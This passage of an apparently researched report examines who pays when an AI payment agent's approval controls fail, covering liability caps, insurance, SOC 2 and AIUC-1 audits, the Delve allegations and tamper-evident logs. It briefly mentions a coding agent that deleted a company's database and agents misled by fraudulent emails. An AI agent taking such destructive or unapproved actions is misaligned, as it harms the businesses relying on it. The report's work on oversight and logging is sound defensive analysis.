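| Exception for gross negligence, if the retailer proves it | $1 million | Legal costs |

A higher cap for data breaches wouldn't help, because the retailer lost money and not data.

These are maximums, and the retailer gets nothing unless it shows that the vendor broke a promise or a legal duty. The vendor may also argue that the $1 million is a consequential loss, which the contract excludes. That argument looks weak, since a payment to the wrong account is a direct result of a failed payment control. The retailer could avoid the argument by listing misdirected payments as direct losses in the contract.

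The cap also makes the retailer's own mistakes matter less. Suppose the retailer left a former manager on the list of approvers, so a court blames it for half the loss and reduces the damages to $500,000. If the cap applies after that reduction, the retailer still gets $60,000, the same as if it had done nothing wrong. It would get less only if it bore more than 94% of the blame.

#### Proving gross negligence

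In some places the law lifts a liability cap for gross negligence even if the contract doesn't. New York's highest court applied this rule in *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992) to a company that monitored fire alarms for a Manhattan skyscraper. A dispatcher had misunderstood a call from the building and ignored several fire signals. The court held that the company couldn't use its contract to limit its liability for gross negligence, and left the question of whether the dispatcher had been grossly negligent for trial.

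A vendor that chose a risky default and described it in the documentation was probably careless at most. A vendor that knew its software was releasing unapproved payments and left it running for a week would face much greater liability.

Suppose the retailer has a 20% chance of proving gross negligence and recovering $1 million, and will otherwise get the capped $60,000. Its claim is then worth an average of $248,000. If the lawsuit costs $150,000, the retailer nets $98,000, only $38,000 more than it would get by accepting the capped amount at the start. The exception is still useful in settlement talks because the vendor can't rule out having to pay the $1 million.

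### Clorox and the help desk

Clorox, the household products company, hired the technology company Cognizant to run its IT service desk. The work included handling passwords, according to Today's General Counsel's *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification* (2025). In 2023 hackers got into Clorox's systems, and in July 2025 Clorox sued Cognizant in a California state court for about $380 million. Roughly $50 million of that was for responding to the attack, and most of the rest was for losses from being unable to ship products.

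Clorox alleges that a hacker repeatedly got employees' passwords just by asking Cognizant's service desk, which didn't check who was calling. Clorox wrote in its complaint that "Cognizant was not duped by any elaborate ploy" (quoted in Insurance Journal, *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking*, 2025).

Cognizant blames Clorox's own security team, which it called "inept", according to Cyber Daily's *Cognizant calls Clorox's cyber team 'inept', accuses it of shifting blame* (2025). Cognizant argues that Clorox hired it for a narrow help-desk service, not to manage cybersecurity. Trustwave made much the same argument after the Target breach.

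Cognizant's argument about the damage is stronger than its argument about the job. A company should limit how far a hacker can get with a few stolen passwords, but a help desk that resets passwords is doing security work even if the contract calls it something else.

*Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the lawsuit continue. The dismissed claim could matter if Cognizant relies on a liability cap, because in California a contract can't protect a company from its own fraud or deliberate harm. Cognizant tells investors that courts may not always enforce its liability limits and that its insurance may not cover a large claim.

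The help desk is in a similar position to a vendor whose own reviewers approve payments. If a reviewer released the $1 million without checking the account number, the retailer would have a much stronger claim under a contract that listed that check as a step in every approval.

### Delta and the untested update

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimates that the outage cost it $500 million. United cancelled about 1,500, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *One year after travel meltdown, Delta-CrowdStrike dispute far from over* (2025).

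Delta argues that CrowdStrike would have found the fault if it had tested the update on a single computer. Delta also alleges that it had opted out of automatic updates and that CrowdStrike therefore had no permission to install this one, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* (2025).

CrowdStrike accepts that it caused the outage but denies that it owes Delta for everything that followed. It blames Delta's slow recovery on outdated systems and says the airline refused its help. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, says the recovery was slow because Delta relied far more on CrowdStrike and Microsoft than its competitors did and had to restart 40,000 servers by hand. CrowdStrike disputes that explanation.

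Delta and CrowdStrike's 2022 contract limits liability and excludes indirect damages, and that cap may matter more than who was at fault. CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, put its liability at less than $10 million in a letter reported in Fortune's *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). That would be under 2% of Delta's loss, a smaller share than the retailer's 6%. A commentator in the magazine Security Management noted that most cybersecurity vendors have similar terms, so a customer can win in court and still spend far more on legal costs than it is awarded.

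Proving gross negligence is probably Delta's best way to recover more than the cap. Georgia law defines gross negligence as the absence of even slight care, and Delta's complaint uses very similar words. In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta's claims for gross negligence and computer trespass to continue.

Reports differ on whether any of Delta's fraud claim survived. Stempel (2025), in *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, reports that Delta could still pursue a narrower claim about an alleged promise not to create an "unauthorized back door" into its computers. CRN and Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* (2025) report that the judge dismissed the fraud claim. Stempel's account fits the quoted parts of the ruling better, because in them the judge rejects only the part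 of the claim based on alleged misrepresentations from before the 2022 contract.

Transportation Today also reads the ruling as a sign that the cap will hold, but the passages it quotes don't settle whether the cap would apply if Delta proved gross negligence. They concern the economic loss rule, which generally stops companies from using negligence claims to recover losses their contract already deals with. The judge wrote that two sophisticated companies could have agreed to avoid that rule.

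The two sides were still exchanging evidence when CrowdStrike reported its results for the quarter to 30 April 2026. In May 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a case that passengers had brought directly against CrowdStrike. The US government has closed its investigation of Delta over the disruption, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

The retailer would have a similar case if an overnight update changed the handling of expired requests from "reject" to "continue". To argue gross negligence, it would want evidence that it had refused automatic updates, or that the vendor could have found the fault with one test payment.

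### What would insurance cover?

The retailer's own insurance may cover some of the remaining $940,000, but each type of policy covers different losses:

- **Crime insurance** covers theft. Some policies also pay when a criminal tricks an employee into sending money, often up to a limit of $250,000 or less.
- **Cyber insurance** covers break-ins and sometimes a supplier's outage.
- **General liability insurance** covers injuries to other people, such as the driver.
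- **Errors and omissions (E&O) insurance** covers mistakes in the services a company sells. The vendor needs this one.

AI agents don't fit neatly into these categories. A policy that covers losses when an employee is tricked may not cover them when an AI agent is tricked. If the agent misread an account number and nobody committed a crime, the crime policy may pay nothing.

#### AI exclusions

Since 2025, some insurers have excluded claims involving AI. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, wrote an "absolute" exclusion for E&O and some other liability policies. It applies to claims arising from anyone's use of AI, including claims that a company had inadequate internal policies on AI or failed in a duty to contain an AI system. An oversight vendor with this exclusion in its E&O policy would have almost no insurance for its main business. Before signing, the retailer should therefore ask to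 see the policy's exclusions as well as a certificate showing $1 million of cover.

Verisk writes standard policy wording that many American insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. If the retailer's policy included one, the insurer could refuse to cover the driver's claim because a generative model had produced the command to restart the belt. The retailer could answer that the injury came from the expired approval request, but it would be arguing this with its insurer while the driver was suing it.

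#### Policies written for AI

Other companies insure the risks that these exclusions leave uncovered. The reinsurer Munich Re has covered the performance of AI systems since 2018. In April 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for legal claims that arise when an AI product performs worse than expected. AIUC, another start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard, AIUC-1.

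A policy that depends on the AI's performance may not suit the retailer. When an approval request expires and the payment goes ahead, the agent may have performed just as it did when the insurer assessed it. The fault is in the approval process, so the policy has to cover failures there as well.

An insurer that covers agents needs to know what they can do without approval, who can stop them, how the company has tested them and what the logs record, and the retailer has to answer accurately. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a cyber policy because its customer, International Control Services, had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The customer agreed to the cancellation, which left it without cover for a recent ransomware attack. A retailer takes the same risk if it tells an insurer that a person approves every payment above $10,000, but requests that expire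 before anyone approves them still go through.

#### When the insurer won't pay

Insurance disputes can last for years even when no AI is involved. In July 2026, two years after the CrowdStrike outage, the insurer Homesite asked a federal court to rule that it owed United nothing for the airline's losses (Romero, 2026, *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered*). United maintains that its policy covers the losses. Homesite argues that third parties have already compensated United in full (Law360, *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*).

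The retailer can't expect an insurer to cover the $60,000 already recovered from the vendor. An insurer that pays first will normally take over the retailer's claim against the vendor (subrogation). The cap then applies to the insurer too, so if it paid the retailer $500,000, it could recover only $60,000 from the vendor. The insurer may charge a higher premium because of this.

### Can a $60,000 fee carry a $1 million loss?

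Vendors have a good argument against unlimited liability. A vendor with 100 customers like the retailer takes in $6 million a year, so one $1 million claim would use up a sixth of that. A faulty update could also affect many customers on the same night, as CrowdStrike's did. If ten customers each lost $1 million, their claims would exceed the vendor's revenue for the year.

The vendor also doesn't control how much is at risk. If the retailer let its agent pay out $20 million a day, the possible loss would grow twentyfold while the fee stayed at $60,000. Alarm companies have long argued that their fees cover monitoring a building, not insuring it, and that the owner can insure it more cheaply. American courts have often accepted this argument when the alarm company was merely careless.

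One argument against a low liability cap is that it gives the vendor little reason to take care, while most of the loss falls on customers who can't inspect or repair its software. Suppose better testing would cost the vendor $150,000 a year and prevent two $1 million losses. Its customers would save $2 million, but the vendor would avoid only $120,000 in claims, which alone wouldn't justify the testing.

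Vendors can answer that they also have a reputation to protect, and CrowdStrike's experience suggests that this pressure is real but limited. Bastian told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that Delta no longer works with the company. Yet CrowdStrike consistently beat its quarterly expectations in the months after the outage, according to CRN. Nearly two years later, in the quarter to April 2026, the outage still cost the company $18.1 million after insurance. CrowdStrike describes its settlement offers to customers as immaterial, and its insurers will cover all of them.

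Removing the cap wouldn't necessarily make a small vendor more careful. A start-up with $300,000 in the bank can't pay more than that, whether it owes $1 million or $10 million. If the start-up had to buy enough insurance to cover its customers' losses, the customers would be more likely to get their money, and the insurer would have a reason to inspect the start-up's software before renewing the policy.

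## Who checks the oversight vendor, and who holds the records?

An insurer may insist on inspecting the vendor's software, but a customer paying $60,000 a year usually has to judge the vendor from documents. American software companies most often provide a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the standards, and only licensed accounting firms can issue the reports, according to Mondaq's *SOC 2 isn't a software feature, it's an independent attestation*.

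### What a SOC 2 report covers

In a Type I report, the auditor gives an opinion on the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months. The retailer could learn from a Type I report that the vendor's software had a setting to refuse expired requests. To learn whether the setting worked from January to June, it would need a Type II report for which the auditor had tested that setting.

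The vendor largely decides what the auditor looks at. A SOC 2 report can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but only security is compulsory. Processing integrity matters most to the retailer because it includes whether a system carries out only authorised transactions. A vendor can truthfully advertise a clean SOC 2 report even if the auditor never examined how its software handles approvals.

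The criteria are also fairly general. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a company's controls don't have to address every detailed point in AICPA's guidance if the company and its auditor conclude that the controls meet the criteria overall. So two vendors with clean reports may have quite different controls.

The retailer should also check the report for any "carve-out", which leaves a subcontractor's controls outside the audit. If the vendor carves out the messaging service that delivers approval requests, the retailer needs separate evidence about that service. The retailer should also look for the list of controls that customers must run themselves, such as removing former employees from the list of approvers. If the retailer skips one of these, the vendor can pass every test and still release the $1 million.

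The AICPA has proposed changes to the criteria and is taking comments until mid-January, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The accounting firm KPMG expects the new version to cover AI.

### What newer certificates and direct tests add

ISO 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A certificate suggests that the vendor has policies, assesses risks and puts people in charge of them. According to the audit firm Sensiba, certification doesn't measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work. Sensiba sells audits against a competing standard, AIUC-1, but its description is fair because ISO 42001 is a management standard.

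AIUC-1, from the insurance start-up AIUC, adds technical tests of the agent. The Cloud Security Alliance says AIUC-1 covers six areas, including security, reliability and accountability, and that its tests check for unauthorised tool calls. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification in October 2026, which they describe as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

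"Approval" in a certificate doesn't necessarily mean approval of payments. According to a summary by Open Cybersecurity, one AIUC-1 requirement covers who signs off changes to an AI system before release. This could stop the vendor's engineers from changing a timeout without permission, but it doesn't cover who approves a $40,000 invoice. AIUC-1 is also written for agents, so it suits a guardian agent better than a simple routing tool. A certificate for the retailer's own agent wouldn't automatically cover the vendor's software.

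A vendor's claim to cover a requirement can also depend on the customer's work. Aguardic, which sells oversight software, lists AIUC-1's rule on unsafe tool calls as "covered" because its product blocks them. But the customer has to write the list of allowed calls and their limits. If the retailer forgot to set a daily limit, Aguardic's software would have no such limit to enforce.

KPMG had one of its own agents certified and lists Cursor as another certified company. Cursor's coding agent deleted PocketOS's database in April 2026. Cursor may have been certified after that, but even an earlier test of its product wouldn't have found the powerful token in PocketOS's files. Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG called the firm's certificate "evidence of rigor" but said it didn't remove the risks, according to the news site CFO Dive.

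The retailer can fill some of the gaps itself:

| Evidence | Approvals | Enforcement | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | Covers them if the vendor put them in scope | Covers it on the same condition | Usually covers security logs, but perhaps not each approval |
| ISO 42001 | Covers policies and who is in charge | Doesn't test whether a bad payment gets through | Covers the process for keeping records |
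| AIUC-1 | Covers sign-off of changes to the AI system | Tests for unauthorised tool calls | Requires records of tool calls and authorisations |
| The retailer's own tests | Let a request expire, or send one to a closed account | Try a payment that breaks a rule | Trace one test payment through every log |

The retailer's own tests can't show which of the vendor's employees can edit a log, so the retailer needs an audit right in the contract. A small customer may get only a yearly call with the vendor's security staff, but it can ask then for a current list of the people who can edit logs.

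### The Delve affair

Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, sold software and support to companies that needed SOC 2 reports and similar certificates. *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) puts its funding at $32 million and its valuation at $300 million. Delve's selling point was speed, and in *Delve*, an anonymous customer, DeepDelver (2026), describes a sales call in which the company promised compliance with ten hours of work. The price of a SOC 2 package started at $15,000 and fell to $6,000, and Delve added ISO 27001, a security certificate, and 200 hours of penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system. The final price therefore allowed at most $30 per hour of testing, even if everything else was free.

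A few hundred customers then received an email claiming that Delve had exposed their audit reports in a public spreadsheet and that the reports were fraudulent. DeepDelver, who worked for one of those customers, investigated with people from other customers that had received the email and published the results in March 2026.

#### The allegations and the denial

The most widely repeated allegation is that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports contained nearly identical text, including the same grammatical mistakes. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) adds that the auditor's conclusions were allegedly identical in all 259 Type II reports, down to a missing word in one sentence. DeepDelver also alleges that Delve supplied minutes of board meetings that never happened, wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, and sent customers to audit firms that approved everything.

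Delve denied this on 20 March. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* states that Delve never issues reports, that independent licensed auditors test the controls and reach the conclusions, and that customers can choose their own auditor. The company says the board minutes are templates for customers to edit, and that similar wording is normal because many companies adopt the same standard controls.

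The denial partly addresses the 493 figure. Auditors commonly use standard wording for their opinions, so a shared mistake proves that somebody copied a template, but it doesn't prove that the tests were skipped. The allegation that conclusions were written before the audit period had ended is more serious, because using a template doesn't explain why a result would exist before its test. By Delve's own account, customers also receive a draft report before the auditors test the controls. That would be harmless if the draft only described the customer's systems, but not if it already contained test results.

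AICPA has since issued guidance for peer reviewers, the accountants who check other accounting firms' work. Under that guidance, audits with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and testing procedures don't meet professional standards, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Delve's customers could reasonably have the same list of controls, but the auditor should still have adapted the tests to each company.

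#### The link to LiteLLM

Delve had handled the certification of LiteLLM, the AI gateway that attackers compromised on 24 March 2026. LiteLLM advertised a SOC 2 Type II report and an ISO 27001 certificate. TechInformed reports that six days after the attack, LiteLLM announced it would seek both again with Vanta, a Delve competitor. Dholakia wrote in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company was also looking for independent auditors. LiteLLM later announced the result in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*.

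There is no evidence that a bad audit caused the attack. SOC 2 is supposed to cover a company's policies on outside software, but malware can still get through, as TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM, an AI project hit by malware* (2026) points out. A careful auditor might have questioned why a security scanner could read LiteLLM's publishing credentials. But even a perfect report might have missed the weakness behind the second attack in October, because LiteLLM had relaxed its release rule only that week.

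Delve also certified Context AI, whose security incident led to a breach at the hosting company Vercel, according to TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident*. The incident is weak evidence against Delve because the company counted more than 1,700 customers, and some customers in any group that large will have security incidents.

#### What has happened since

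On 24 March, Delve offered its customers free repeat audits and penetration tests. In early April it said an intruder posing as a customer had breached its systems, according to a timeline by Infinity Compliance. A breach might explain how documents got out, but it has no bearing on whether the audits were genuine. The day after that statement, Delve confirmed that it had parted ways with its backer Y Combinator. Y Combinator quietly removed Delve from its directory, The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported later that week. Delve's co-founder Karun Kaushik apologised for failings during rapid growth and promised a new network of auditors, but did not admit fraud.

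The only official step so far appears to be a notice from the AICPA, which is looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed "compliance vendor". The AICPA can discipline its own members and refer unlicensed firms to state accountancy boards. No regulator seems to have charged Delve or issued an order against it. Business Insider reports that one lawsuit over the Mercor breach names Delve and LiteLLM's maker as defendants, but the claims in it are also only allegations.

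### The vendor pays its own auditor

Delve's critics accuse it of corrupting the audits, but even an ordinary audit involves a conflict of interest. The vendor chooses the accounting firm, pays it and can hire another next year. Compliance platforms add a second conflict, since an auditor that gets most of its clients from one platform has good reason to please it.

The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* lists arrangements that can threaten an auditor's independence, such as a platform setting the audit fee, imposing a fixed deadline, sitting in on the auditor's discussions with the client or charging the auditor to see evidence. Accountants' ethics rules may also forbid advertising a "100% pass rate". The profession had warned about rushed reports before DeepDelver's post, in the same journal's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*.

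Accountants mostly police themselves. Since June, AICPA staff have planned to contact peer reviewers early when a firm performs SOC 2 audits. A reviewer who sees warning signs will often compare about five audits, which should be enough to notice if they are identical. But Oliver notes in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that it is less clear who does the checking when private companies use these reports to win contracts.

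AIUC also insures agents, so if it certifies an unsafe one, it or the insurers behind it may have to pay the claims. This should make it more careful than an auditor who collects a fee either way, at least while its policies' payout limits are high enough to matter. But AIUC also wants more companies to buy certificates, and KPMG joined the group that helps shape the standard when it got its own certificate.

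The simplest remedy is for customers to choose and pay the auditor. If 20 of the vendor's customers each contributed $2,000, they would have $40,000 for an audit that covers payment approvals. They would still need the vendor's permission and one customer willing to organise the other 19.

### What can a customer who relied on a bad report say?

Suppose the retailer's vendor got its SOC 2 report through Delve, and the retailer accepted it in January 2026. If someone sues the retailer for carelessness, the retailer can argue that it behaved reasonably because a licensed firm had signed the report, the audit covered the approval software, and nobody had publicly questioned Delve's work. It couldn't have noticed that 493 reports were alike, because it had seen only one. A bank with 30 suppliers certified through Delve would have a harder time arguing this, because it could have compared their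 reports.

The defence is much weaker if nobody read the report. Workplace Privacy Report, a blog by lawyers at Jackson Lewis, warns managers of American employee benefit plans that simply collecting a SOC 2 report may not satisfy their duty of prudence. The retailer's duties are different, but a court could easily reason the same way. The lawyers suggest asking which systems the audit covered, when the tests took place, what has changed since and who did the work. Notes from January showing that the retailer asked these questions would help it more than the report itself.

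After March 2026, the retailer could no longer claim to be unaware of the allegations. IANS advises customers to get written confirmation that the auditors designed and ran their own tests. Trusting the old report for months longer would look careless even if the allegations turned out to be false, because checking would have taken so little effort.

Companies that hired Delve directly are in a worse position. DeepDelver admits their own company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them. A company can't credibly claim its auditor deceived it if it signed minutes of a meeting it never held.

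None of these arguments cancels the retailer's $1 million debt to the supplier. The retailer could try to recover some of that money from the vendor, for providing a false document, or from the accounting firm. Suing the accounting firm would be difficult in the many American states that limit which outsiders can sue an accountant for a careless report.

### What should the record of an approval contain?

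A SOC 2 report describes the vendor's controls in general, but the retailer needs the log to find out why one payment went wrong. The vendor often holds the only copy, and it may be the party at fault.

A log can be long and still leave out what matters. StackOne, which sells software that connects agents to business systems, argues that companies record plenty about the model, such as its version and running costs, but too little about what the agent did. For the $1 million payment, a useful record would contain:

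- **The proposed action:** the amount, the full account number, the invoice, and a request number that also appears in the agent platform's log and the bank's.
- **The rule version:** the threshold, timeout and list of approvers at that moment, since somebody may have changed them the next day.
- **The approver:** the person's name and how they logged in. If a payment needs two people, a control that Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency* (2026) lists for high-risk actions, the log needs both.
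- **What the approver saw:** a copy of the screen or message. If it showed the supplier's name but not the account number, even a careful manager could have approved the wrong account.
- **The times:** when the software sent the request, when the manager opened it and when an answer arrived.
- **The result:** approved, refused or expired, and what the software then did.

The shared request number is easy to forget. NHIMG's *AIUC-1 compliance depends on a control plane for AI agents* warns that AIUC-1's logging rule is hard to satisfy when several systems keep logs and nothing connects the entries. Without a shared number, an investigator has to match the agent's request to the manager's answer by time, which becomes guesswork at 200 requests a day.

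### Keeping the record honest

The retailer's first protection is its own copy of the log. The vendor's software can send each entry to storage the retailer controls as soon as it creates the entry. A nightly transfer is cheaper, but an intruder who breaks in at noon could edit that day's entries until the transfer runs. The storage should also prevent the retailer's staff from changing entries, because a manager who approved a bad payment has as much reason to alter the log as the vendor does.

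Tamper-evident logs reveal changes to their entries. They use a hash function, which turns any text into a short code, called a hash. Changing a single digit of the text produces a completely different hash. Each new entry includes the hash of the one before it, so the entries form a chain.

Suppose entry 501 records that a request expired, and someone changes "expired" to "approved". The entry's fingerprint will no longer match the one stored in entry 502. To hide the change, that person has to replace the fingerprint in entry 502, which breaks the match with entry 503, and so on to the end of the log.

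A vendor that controls the entire log can rewrite the whole chain in seconds, so someone else has to hold a recent fingerprint of it. A fingerprint made with the common hash function SHA-256 fits in 64 characters, so the vendor could email one to the retailer every hour. If the vendor then altered anything older than the last email, it would create a mismatch that the retailer could find.

AERF, a format for recording agents' actions, uses such a chain and adds a digital signature and, in its full version, a standard timestamp. It stores a fingerprint of the supporting evidence, so the retailer could prove which invoice the manager saw without copying bank details into the log. AERF leaves the customer to decide where to store the records, how long to keep them and who may read them.

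A perfect chain can still contain a false entry if the software recorded something incorrectly. It also won't include payments that bypassed the software, so the retailer still needs its morning comparison with the bank's list.

#### Who gets access after an incident?

The first step should be to stop all deletion of records, including the automatic clearing of old entries. The vendor needs to read its logs to find the fault, but it should no longer be able to change them. The retailer should get a complete copy of the logs within a day, including approvals, changes to settings and actions by the vendor's staff. If the two companies disagree about what happened, an outside investigator should be able to examine both copies.

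Regulators and insurers may need much of the same material. The supplier needs only the entries about its own payment, and giving it the rest would expose other companies' bank details. The driver with the broken arm may have to sue before seeing any records, so a promise to preserve them is particularly valuable to people outside the contract.

If the log disappears, the retailer shouldn't count on a court to make up for the missing evidence. In American federal courts, a judge can tell a jury to assume a lost electronic record was unfavourable only if the party that lost it meant to keep it from the other side. A vendor that forgot to make a backup would escape that penalty.

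### Should the overseer be independent of the agent platform?

If the retailer used the approval tools built into its agent platform, one company would run the agent, approve or block its actions, and keep the records of both. That company would also have a reason to block few actions, because it earns more when customers use their agents more, and frequent refusals make its product look bad. After a loss, its log would be the main evidence about its own software. A separate vendor would at least give the retailer a second record from a company with different interests.

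An independent gateway can also apply the same rules to every agent. NHIMG advises companies to treat any direct connection between an agent and a tool as an audit gap until every request must pass through a checkpoint.

The main objection to a separate layer is that it has less information than the platform. In the earlier example of a fraudulent email that changes a supplier's account number, the platform may have a record of the email and the agent's later steps, while the gateway may receive only a request to pay $9,500 to a valid account. The platform could send the gateway more information, but the gateway would then depend on the platform to report it correctly.

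Each extra layer can also fail. If the platform and the vendor each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, both are working about 99.8% of the time, and the agent's payments stop for roughly 17 hours a year instead of nine. If the vendor instead fails open, payments continue unchecked during its outages. The vendor also becomes another company with access to the retailer's credentials, and that kind of access made LiteLLM a valuable target.

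Whether the platform or an independent vendor should run a check depends on how much context the check needs. An independent vendor needs very little to compare an amount with a limit, or an account number with an approved list. Judging whether an email has manipulated the agent takes much more, and the platform is better placed to do that. The retailer could let the platform stop suspicious payments early, but let only the independent vendor release money. If the platform stopped a legitimate payment by mistake, an invoice would be delayed. If it missed a fraudulent one, $1 million would go to a stranger only if the vendor's check failed too.

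## How should responsibility for approvals, enforcement and logs be divided?

Letting only an independent vendor release money settles who runs the check. It doesn't settle who bears the loss when a bad payment gets through anyway. Lawmakers, or the two companies in their contract, could follow any of four principles:

- The deployer bears everything.
- Whoever could have prevented the failure most cheaply bears it.
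- Each component has one responsible party.
- Every party is fully answerable, and they settle the bill between themselves.

### The deployer bears everything

This rule is the easiest for outsiders because the unpaid supplier, the injured driver and the regulator all know whom to approach, and none of them has to understand the approval software. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, accept that regulators must treat the company using the AI as primarily responsible. The company can't control everything the AI does, but it governs the setting in which the AI acts on its behalf.

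The rule also makes the retailer consider whether to use an agent at all. In a survey of the economics of liability, Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) point out that people who can escape liability by taking reasonable care have no reason to count the harm they still cause, so they do too much of the risky activity. If the agent saved the retailer $40,000 a year but cost $59,000 in precautions and expected losses, the retailer would do better to pay invoices by hand, but it would notice this only if it bore those costs.

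But the retailer may be paying for mistakes it had no way to see. Reed and colleagues explain that suppliers often withhold what they know about risks for commercial reasons, which leaves the user liable for risks it can neither understand nor control. (Microsoft, itself a supplier, funded their research, though their argument would bring suppliers more regulation.) A vendor that bears none of the losses also has less reason to prevent them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as a general problem when several parties could each reduce a risk but the rules leave one of them bearing none of the loss.

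Within the retailer, blame may pass further down to individual staff. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for liability that falls by default on the nearest human operator, who had little control. The manager who approved 200 requests in a day is in that position, because somebody else chose the threshold and the number of approvers.

### The cheapest cost avoider bears it

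The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this principle in 1970. As Schäfer and Schönenberger explain it, people who could bargain freely in advance would agree that whoever can prevent an accident most cheaply should do so. Strangers usually can't bargain in advance, so a court should assign the loss to the party who would have borne it under such an agreement.

In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Hirschoff turned the idea into a test for courts. The court asks which party was better placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. It doesn't have to work out the ideal precaution itself, which would help a judge who has no experience configuring approval software.

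Schäfer and Schönenberger limit the principle to accidents that either party could have prevented alone. Preventing approval failures often requires both parties to act. The vendor can block a payment when its approval request expires, but the retailer still has to cancel credentials that bypass the vendor.

The answer also depends on the precaution in question. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) applies the same theory to AI agents and concludes that liability should often lean towards developers, because they control the design and the safeguards, while users typically lack expertise and control. That reasoning fits a consumer whose shopping agent buys the wrong thing better than it fits a retailer that writes its own payment rules and names its own approvers. The principle works better when applied to a single, specific failure than as a general clause in a contract.

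### Each component has one responsible party

This is the Coalition for Secure AI's rule for dividing up an AI system. It is useful because the companies can apply it before anything goes wrong. The owner of the timeout setting and the owner of the list of approvers can each check their own part.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, add a condition to this kind of division. They ask whether an online platform may refuse AI agents that act for its users. Under their "certified delegation", the platform can refuse an agent that has not met a verifiable standard on matters such as authorisation, logging and risk. Once an agent meets the standard, the platform can no longer refuse it merely for being automated, but can shut it out again if it later breaks the rules.

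The retailer could treat its vendor similarly, letting the vendor's software release payments above $10,000 only while it passed agreed tests, and taking that power back after a failed test. The power would then depend on evidence, much as a card merchant's requirement counts as "not in place" when the merchant's provider can't show that it meets the requirement.

Zhang and Xu also suggest that responsibility should fall on the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control each risk. An agent's provider would answer for failing to keep required logs or for misleading claims about compliance, and a certifier for grossly negligent reviews. In their simulations, certified delegation did better than full platform control and full user control in 13 of 14 versions of the model. But they chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanism rather than estimating them from real cases. Their model also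 has no oversight vendor, so it supports the retailer's version only by analogy.

Dividing a system into components creates gaps between them. Nobody was responsible for sending the warning when the retailer's manager left. Reed and colleagues raise a related difficulty, which is that several reasonable choices can interact to cause harm. A five-minute timeout and a rule that sends requests to one senior manager may each be sensible, but together they fail whenever that manager is on a plane.

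### Every party is fully answerable

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, reject the idea that more responsibility for one party means less for another. They are writing about answerability, the duty to give the people affected an explanation and justification of what happened. It doesn't imply blame. Someone who sets an agent's rules can do everything properly and still be answerable for harm, because they had the chance to take precautions against that kind of harm.

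If the provider's software also failed, the provider is fully answerable too. They call this "shared, not distributed". The retailer would have to explain why a former manager was on its list of approvers, and the provider would have to explain why its software released money that nobody had approved. Neither could refuse on the grounds that the other was more at fault.

This is attractive for the unpaid supplier, because each company would otherwise refer it to the other for answers. But Baum and colleagues leave open who must pay. They also limit their account to one person supervising one or more agents, excluding institutional deployers and oversight shared by several people. Applying it to a retailer and its vendor therefore extends their argument beyond the cases they cover.

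Joint and several liability works for compensation roughly as shared answerability works for explanations. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a victim who loses $100,000 and is 1% at fault, while one defendant is also 1% at fault and the other is 98% at fault. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect $99,000 from either defendant. Under proportionate liability, the defendant with 1% of the fault owes only $1,000, so the victim cannot recover the remaining $98,000 if the other defendant has no money.

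To test where blame goes when an AI system is involved, the same researchers asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors in two scenarios each, and 36% of them put some of the fault on the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again. In 27% to 73% of the responses that had blamed the AI, depending on how one counts, the jurors moved some of that blame to the victim or the person using the AI.

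Shifting blame to the victim can leave them with no damages. Haykel counts five American jurisdictions where a victim who is even 1% at fault generally recovers nothing, and 33 states where a victim recovers nothing once their share of the fault reaches a cut-off of 50% or 51%. If a jury put half the blame on the delivery driver for leaning on the conveyor belt, the driver would get nothing in the ten states with the 50% cut-off and half the damages in the 23 with the 51% cut-off.

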